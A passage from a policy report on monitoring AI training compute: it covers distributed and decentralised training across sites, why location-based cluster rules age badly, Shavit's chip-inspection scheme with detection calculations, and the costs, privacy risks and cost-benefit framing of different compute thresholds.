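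Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s, so hobbyists with gaming computers could not have taken part. Every participant would have had to register under MIRI's draft treaty, even without the rule on distributed training.

Google has studied the same methods for its own data centres. In earlier versions, every site had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a central program that merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later.

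Google simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so that one broke down about every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight independent groups, 88% of chip time went into useful training, compared with 58% when they worked as one group. Both setups produced about equally good models. Google also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, in its announcement of the method (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

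All of these runs are small compared with those at the frontier. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so by this rule its training took about 4.8 x 10^23 operations.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, failure test (2026) | 5 billion | 3 x 10^22 | 1/17,000 |
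| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 x 10^22 | 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 x 10^23 | 1/1,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Not published | About 5 x 10^26 | 1 |

The figure for Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in late 2025, is an outside estimate. The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger, so the gap may be wider than the table shows.

### One developer with several large sites

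The policy debate often mixes up two situations. In one, a single company trains a model across several of its own data centres. In the other, many independent participants pool their chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose calling the first "distributed" and the second "decentralised", because they raise different problems for regulators. (Epoch AI calls both decentralised.)

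Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, and Google has done the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances between sites. Companies split training this way mainly because it is hard to get several gigawatts of electricity in one place.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, sketches a 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect them. The sites could perform 5 x 10^28 operations in about 100 days, a hundred times as many as training Grok 4 took.

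The sites would synchronise after every batch, as in ordinary training, so the plan doesn't need DiLoCo. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and Epoch AI allows another quarter of a second for communication, which would add at most five days to the run. Distance adds little delay, since a signal needs only 24 milliseconds to cross the whole network. The volume of data is the hard part, because the imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. Neighbouring sites would need links of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

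Even this network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Getting permits to lay cables across many states could be harder than paying for them, and more sites mean more things that can fail. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and spread out only when they run short of power.

Inspectors can deal with this kind of distributed training fairly easily. The smallest site in the plan would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 chips, and satellites can spot sites less than a tenth that size. The authorities would also know about the company, and would only need a rule that counts its sites together.

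### A network of many small sites

Training over the internet is harder to monitor, because no single site has to be conspicuous. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't prevent much larger runs of this kind, since developers have not yet combined all the methods for reducing the bandwidth they need. The difficulty is getting enough chips. The largest active network that Epoch AI found performed about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, about 1/300 of the rate of a leading data centre.

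Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in these networks' training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years.

More recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which its developers described about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, just enough to keep pace with the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason to doubt that 20-fold growth will last.

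Epoch AI uses two older projects to judge how large such networks could become. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.4 x 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A training network of that speed could complete a run of about 2 x 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 x 10^27 operations.

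Folding@home and Bitcoin are both loose comparisons for distributed AI training. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's speed doesn't translate directly to AI, which involves very different work. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train models, so Bitcoin is mainly evidence of how much equipment people will buy if a network pays them. Epoch AI thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

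That is reassuring for a regime that covers only the largest runs, but less so for one with a low limit. Training Covenant-72B already took about half of the 10^24 operations at which MIRI's proposed ban begins. If the compute used in distributed runs grows fivefold a year, a successor could pass that limit within about six months. A network as fast as Folding@home could reach 20 times the limit, which would also exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

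Algorithmic progress helps these networks as well. If each year their compute grew fivefold and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, they could match Grok 4 about two and a half years after Covenant-72B. This estimate ignores the performance they lose by communicating less.

Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 were public projects that published their results, so their aims differed from those of a developer trying to avoid a reporting rule. Rahman (2026) found in simulations that a developer could cross training-compute thresholds using clusters that were each below the reporting size, at a premium that rises steeply with scale. Cost is therefore a stronger deterrent to evasion at high thresholds than at low ones.

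Splitting the model between sites, so that no site needs room for all of it, could also make small sites more useful. The start-up Pluralis Research has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way with volunteers. Large models may suit this approach better than small ones. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that sites exchange but quadruples the computing, so communication takes a smaller share of the time. If this approach works for much larger models, MIRI's memory limit on small clusters will become less effective.

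The second is reinforcement learning. Most of the work is having the model attempt problems, and a site can do that with a copy that is a few updates old. It then sends back the attempts instead of a gradient as large as the model. Prime Intellect trained a reasoning model, INTELLECT-2, using over 800 machines, and generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training itself. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, though they can't tell whether distributed training was the cause.

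### Why rules based on location age badly

The 2023 US executive order counted machines as a cluster only if they were in a single data centre and their links exceeded 100 gigabits per second. That reasonably described how companies trained large models at the time. But if a company had 30,000 H100s at each of five sites, no site would have exceeded the order's threshold of about 100,000 H100s (counting 16-bit operations), even though the sites together could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 19 days.

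Lawmakers could lower the link speed that defines a cluster, as MIRI does with its limit of 25 gigabits per second, but no limit would separate distributed training from everyday internet use. Google's 12-billion-parameter run used links of 5 gigabits per second or less. A limit below 5 gigabits per second would treat an ordinary business internet connection as part of a cluster, so two unrelated companies in different cities could count as one cluster.

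MIRI's draft and the November 2026 US rule on foreign data centres also count sites that work together, whatever the speed of the link. This definition describes the problem correctly, but an inspector can't tell from the hardware whether two sites are cooperating, so someone has to report it or examine what the chips are doing.

Counting all the chips that one organisation owns or rents avoids these difficulties. Distance reduces what a given number of chips can do only by lowering their utilisation, and low-communication methods reduce that loss. Kryś and colleagues stress that these methods change how developers can use compute but don't reduce how much they need. A rule based on total holdings would therefore cover the company with five sites even if its engineers found a better way to connect them. Baker and colleagues already define a large cluster by who controls the chips.

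Total holdings are less useful when many owners each contribute a little, but the authority can then turn to the organisers. Anyone could contribute to training Covenant-72B, but its software scored the contributions and selected which ones to use, and all the updates passed through one company's storage service. Kryś and colleagues found that no training network was fully decentralised in mid-2025, although some developers had made that their goal. If they achieve it, there may be no organiser to regulate, and a registry of individual chips would become more important.

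A distributed run would also be harder to stop. Closing a data centre ends a run contained entirely within it. In Google's tests, training continued on the remaining chips after whole groups had failed. A government that ordered one participant to disconnect would slow the run but not end it, and some of the other participants might be abroad.

A customer renting chips could divide a training run between several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Low-communication methods make it more practical because the parts need to exchange data less often. A provider could therefore comply fully with the law and still not know that its customer had crossed a threshold.

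Cloud companies would therefore have to share information about their large customers. To avoid revealing commercial secrets to competitors, each company could tell the authority how much compute a customer had rented, and the authority could add up the totals. Banks have a similar arrangement for customers who split a large cash deposit into small ones. Reporting on compute would work only if providers checked identities well enough to recognise the same customer under different company names, and if providers in other countries took part. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on identity checks and on monitoring what customers run was not progressing fast enough to reduce this risk.

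## What monitoring costs and how the cost depends on coverage

The cost of registers, inspections and identity checks depends mainly on how many owners the rules cover. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an authority could monitor most of the chips by dealing with those companies alone. To cover the rest, it would have to deal with many more owners, most of whom have far fewer chips.

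### How many chips there are and who has them

In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The number has certainly grown since. The count is based on chips' 8-bit speed, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, whereas MIRI's draft treaty uses 16-bit speed. Most recent AI chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so this probably makes little difference to the total.

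Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its newsletter gives the share as about two-thirds. Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, so a registry could record a large part of its sales by covering only those buyers.

AI developers often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. According to Epoch AI, five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with SpaceXAI using the least (0.6 million) and OpenAI the most (1.7 million).

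Much less is known about how owners divide their chips into clusters. Epoch AI's list of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's stock of AI chips. Owners outside the top five, including some large cloud companies and Chinese firms, hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. If a tenth of that were in clusters of 16, there would be about 27,000 such clusters to register.

An authority that accounted for 99% of the stock would still miss enough chips for a very large training run:

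| Share missed | H100-equivalents | Clusters of 16 | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150,000 | 9,400 | 20 days | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 940 | 6 months | 2 days |
| 0.01% | 1,500 | 94 | 5 years | 20 days |

The times hold if one developer controls all the missing chips and gets 40% utilisation from them with 16-bit numbers. A loss of 1% is plausible, since CNAS's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone.

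Public statistics are too rough to reveal a gap of this size. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind's computing power runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread ten times as large as 1% of the world's stock. Chips can also take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation. An authority that wants to notice 150,000 missing chips has to count chips, and it has to do so by sampling because it can't examine all of them.

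### What an inspector could learn from one chip

CNAS's random inspections would show whether an owner still has a chip. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for inspectors to learn what the chip has been doing as well. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme is a design with unsolved parts, and it works like this:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage.
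2. The chip also computes a hash of those weights, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would match. It keeps the hash in memory that the owner can't alter or sends it to a trusted server.
3. For each training run, the owner keeps a transcript of the data, the settings and a series of intermediate copies of the model. The owner gives inspectors hashes of the transcript.
4. Inspectors select chips at random. They check each one's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering.
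5. Inspectors then test whether the transcript would have produced the logged weights, by repeating short stretches of the training on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

If the transcript is genuine, inspectors can learn from the trusted cluster how much compute the run used, whether the data included forbidden material, or how the model scores on a test, without seeing the data or the weights. The chip copies its memory at random times because an owner who knew the timing could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

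The last step is the weakest because an owner might construct a false transcript that leads to the same weights. Shavit leaves it to future research to design a test that reliably detects this. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, so that an owner has to commit to a transcript without knowing how they will examine it. Three years later, Ansari still classed the method as needing research and development.

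### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can use the same calculation as in CNAS's scheme for missing chips. If each random check has a chance p of revealing a breach, the chance that at least one of n checks reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

About 300 checks give a 95% chance of detecting a breach that involves 1% of the chips. Detecting one that involves 0.1% with the same probability takes about 3,000. These numbers are the same whether the stock is 100,000 chips or 15 million. But a training run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger stock, so inspectors need more checks to find it.

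In Shavit's version, a chip must have taken part in the forbidden run and also have logged some of its weights, so

p = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × m))

H is the size of the run in operations, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the total number of chips. The first part of the formula is the share of all chips that the run needs. The second part is the chance that a chip logs its weights at least once in m days, if it does so f times a day on average. If a chip logs its weights once every ten days on average and inspections are monthly, that chance is 95%.

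Applied to a stock of 15 million H100s, with Shavit's target of a 90% chance of detection, the formula gives:

| Size of run, H | H100s needed to do it in a year | Checks per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,200 | 11,500 | 12 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 115,000 | 115 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 1.15 million | 1,150 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 3 | 11.5 million | 11,500 |

The last column uses Shavit's assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. Each time the limit falls tenfold, the number of inspectors needed rises tenfold. With a limit of 10^23 operations, which MIRI's draft sets for post-training, inspectors would make nearly as many checks a year as there are chips.

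These figures overstate the number of checks needed if a violator's chips run below full speed, which Shavit assumes they don't. At 40% utilisation, the run would need 2.5 times as many chips, and inspectors could find it with 40% of the checks. However, the figures cover only runs that reach at least twice the size H, because weights logged before a run passes H are not evidence of a violation. To catch runs as soon as they pass a legal limit, inspectors would have to set H well below that limit.

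A much larger problem is that inspectors can only select chips they know about, which excludes any that were never registered. Many older chips also lack the security features that the logging needs. Shavit accepts that unmonitored chips limit how small a run the scheme can detect.

Owners could also evade the checks by splitting a run among themselves. For a company with 100,000 H100s, about 770 checks a year would be enough to catch a run of 10^25 operations. If ten companies each contributed a tenth of the chips for the run, inspectors would need about ten times as many checks at any one company to catch it. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock, as the table does. He thinks this is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

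In 2023 Shavit estimated that detecting training runs of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Governments have therefore paid for an inspectorate of that size before, but one might not work as well for chips because, unlike nuclear material, they don't give off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border. A count of inspectors also leaves out equipment, laboratories and analysts.

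### Who would pay

Inspectors are only one of the costs, and many of the others fall on people who would never meet one.

| Cost | Who bears it | What happens as the threshold falls |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, instruments and trusted clusters | Governments | Rises steeply |
| Reports and stored records | Owners and developers | Rises with the number of owners, and is heaviest per chip for small ones |
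| Changes to chips | Chip designers, then their customers | Changes little once the design exists |
| Lost computing time | Owners | Rises slowly, because large owners already have most of the chips |
| Exposure of secrets | Companies and armed forces | Rises with the number of sites and the depth of the checks |
| Loss of privacy | Cloud customers and small owners | Rises as the rules reach ordinary users |
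| Lost sales | Chip makers | Depends on whether buyers can get unmonitored chips elsewhere |
| Abuse of the new powers | Anyone who depends on the monitored chips | Rises with what officials can see or switch off |

Most of these have no price attached. Official estimates cover mainly the first two rows, and only for rules much narrower than MIRI's.

### The official estimates

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, it estimated that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying, or about two and a half full-time jobs. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. With 15 companies, the average would be about 330 hours a year each.

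Companies would have spent those hours reporting, each quarter, any training run or cluster above the executive order's thresholds that they had or planned for the next six months. (The draft excluded sparse speeds, but the executive order did not.) BIS would then have sent questions about security, safety tests and who held the model's weights, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

The estimate is low because the high threshold meant that few organisations had to report. If 10,000 organisations had to report and each spent the same 330 hours, the total would be 3.3 million hours, or about 1,650 full-time jobs. A university with 24 chips would presumably have less to report than OpenAI, but it would have no compliance department, and even a simple 20-hour form would take it more hours per chip than OpenAI would spend.

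The best official cost figures for the Chip Security Act come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the version a House committee approved in March, estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each, and puts the total at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. These staff would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress, but there would be too few of them to inspect large numbers of chips.

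CBO also finds that the bill's requirements for private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the level above which the law treats such requirements as a major burden. This finding covers only companies that don't need an export licence and would have to give the government information when asked. It leaves out what Nvidia and other exporters would spend on location checks for the chips they need a licence to sell, because the rules CBO follows don't count conditions attached to an export licence as a burden on private companies.

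A separate bill would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts outside the normal civil-service pay scales. CBO's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) estimates that each would cost about $390,000 per year, including salary, benefits and operating expenses, and that the total would be $45 million through 2031. An inspectorate that had to find tampered chips or forged transcripts would need at least some experts like these.

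The 115 inspectors needed to catch runs of 10^25 operations would cost about $28 million a year, at $240,000 each. Catching runs of 10^24 would cost $275 million a year, and runs of 10^23 about $2.8 billion. These estimates are rough extrapolations from office staff and exclude travel, shipping and equipment. The $275 million is about half of one percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI alone has committed to spend on compute in 2026, so the cost of paying inspectors is a weak argument against a limit as low as 10^24.

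### Changing the chips and slowing them down

The cheapest technical measures use existing chip features and cloud company records. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an authority could learn a good deal about those chips from a few sets of records. For location checks, Ansari cites an estimate that the landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, not including the cost of investigating chips that fail the check.

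New hardware would take much longer. Ansari quotes an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters and similar controls inside the chip, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. On Ansari's more pessimistic assumptions, governments could lose the power to impose such designs around 2032, because by then other countries may have their own chip factories and developers may be able to train models on scattered chips.

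The extra circuits might be small. One design puts 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be bigger to protect against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Another design routes everything that enters or leaves the AI chip through a separate guard processor, and Ansari found no published work on how much that would slow the chip down. The paper gives no estimate of how much any of these measures would add to manufacturing costs.

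The traffic readers that Baker and colleagues propose could work with existing hardware, though some versions would require redesigned equipment around the chip. Governments would also have to build trusted clusters to analyse the results. Relying on the chips' own security features could be more expensive, because owners may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the quickest measures to put in place.

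Monitoring can also waste computing time. In Shavit's scheme, owners lose time whenever a chip pauses to copy its weights. They also have to store transcripts, in which each intermediate copy of a large model may take terabytes, and someone has to pay for repeating parts of the training. Shavit expects these costs to grow in proportion to the owner's total compute. He doesn't estimate them, but says owners would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%. For a company that spends $50 billion a year on compute, those overheads would cost $500 million and $10 billion. Even the lower figure is more than the pay of all the inspectors needed for a limit of 10^24.

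The pauses could slow training considerably in large clusters, because chips that train one model together have to wait for each other. If each of 10,000 chips paused once every ten days to copy its weights, the run would be interrupted about every 86 seconds. If each pause lasted one second (an assumption for illustration), the run would lose about 1% of its time. With 100,000 chips, it would lose about 12%.

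An authority could reduce this loss by asking for copies less often and inspecting more chips. If chips made a copy every 100 days instead of every ten, they would pause a tenth as often. The chance that a chip had logged anything within a month would fall from 95% to 26%, so inspectors would need 3.7 times as many checks. For runs of 10^26 operations, the authority would need 42 inspectors instead of 12, which would add about $7 million a year in pay. The extra spending would be well worth it if it saved a single leading developer a tenth of its computing time.

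### Secrets, privacy and power

A developer's main fear is probably that inspectors will leak or steal its model. Shavit's hashes and trusted cluster address this. Owners who don't want foreigners in their data centres could also send the selected chips to a neutral site with the storage removed. These protections depend on both sides trusting the same small cluster, and Shavit concedes that such clusters may be quite hard to maintain. An armed force that took part would also reveal how many chips it has and where, because a register records both.

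The register would be a target for theft. BIS called the information it planned to collect "extremely sensitive", and it would have included the location of each large cluster and the measures that protect it. Federal law would have kept the reports confidential, but a foreign intelligence service could still steal them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly objects that the Chip Security Act's tracking features could create new weaknesses in the chips.

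Shavit's scheme also burdens small owners. They have to keep a transcript of every run on the monitored chips, however small, because a fragment of a model's weights doesn't show whether it came from a giant training run or a student's experiment. Shavit would like to exempt some chips used for teaching and small-scale research, but that requires a way to stop people from connecting the exempt chips for a larger run.

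Cloud customers lose some privacy even if nobody reads their data. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs, with 95% accuracy according to Ansari. If the software misjudged 5% of jobs in practice, it would be wrong about 5,000 of a provider's 100,000 jobs, and many of those customers would have to explain what they were doing. Ansari also found no published measurement of how often power readings alone would cause false alarms. Privacy law can also limit monitoring. Huizenga's amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), directs the Commerce Department to work out how its chip rules can apply in countries that restrict data transfers.

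Governments could also misuse the monitoring tools they build. Officials could use a registry to find computers to seize, and one country could use a remote off-switch to shut down another's hospitals along with its AI laboratories. Ansari warns that large AI companies might shape the rules to disadvantage smaller rivals, and that authoritarian governments might use the rules to suppress research. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards are easier to keep when the threshold for monitoring is high. Shavit rules out extending hardware checks to personal computers for ethical reasons, though he accepts that people can do serious harm with small models.

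Monitoring could raise or lower American companies' chip sales. CBO expects BIS to refuse more export licences under the Chip Security Act, but does not estimate the value of the lost sales. Nvidia's expected loss of up to $5.5 billion on the H20 came from a licence requirement that stopped sales, so it is a poor guide to the cost of monitoring chips that companies may sell. Shavit argues, as do Baker and colleagues, that reliable checks could replace some bans and let American companies sell more. But American companies could lose customers if buyers can get similar chips without monitoring from a Chinese supplier.

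### Whether cost should decide the threshold

Governments often decide how strict a safety rule should be by comparing its cost with the harm it prevents. In the simplest version, monitoring is worth paying for if

reduction in the yearly chance of a catastrophe × size of the loss > yearly cost

Lowering the smallest detectable run from 10^25 to 10^24 operations would add about $250 million a year in inspectors' pay. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion (a round number chosen for illustration), the extra inspectors would be worth hiring if they reduced its yearly chance by more than one in 40,000. If other costs raised the total to $2.5 billion a year, the reduction would have to be more than one in 4,000.

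The required reduction in risk is small, but nobody can tell whether a given threshold achieves it, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate such a small change in probability. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone will find the condition easy to satisfy, while someone who considers this a fantasy will put the reduction at zero. Better cost figures won't settle this disagreement, because it is about the danger.

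The calculation works even less well for human extinction, which has no agreed monetary value. If the loss is large enough, almost any expense or intrusion looks justified, including surveillance of every home computer. But it might also be a catastrophe if a government used its control over chips to entrench itself in power permanently, and the small probability of that has to be counted against monitoring. The comparison then depends on two tiny probabilities that nobody knows.

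It is more useful to choose the target first, by judging which training runs are dangerous and how many missed ones are tolerable, and then use cost figures to find the cheapest way to meet it. Those figures show, for example, that hiring more inspectors is far cheaper than frequently pausing large clusters, and that the cheapest place to start is with the existing records of a few large owners.

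Cost also affects how well a regime works, so it matters even to people who would accept any expense to prevent a catastrophe. Shavit points out that, in the history of arms control, the strictest verification may have been of limited use because it made states less willing to comply. Ansari cites a mathematical model of export controls in which very strict controls push the rival country to develop its own chips faster and very lax ones are easy to evade. If China refused a 16-chip threshold but would accept one of several thousand chips and let inspectors check it, the higher threshold would prevent more.
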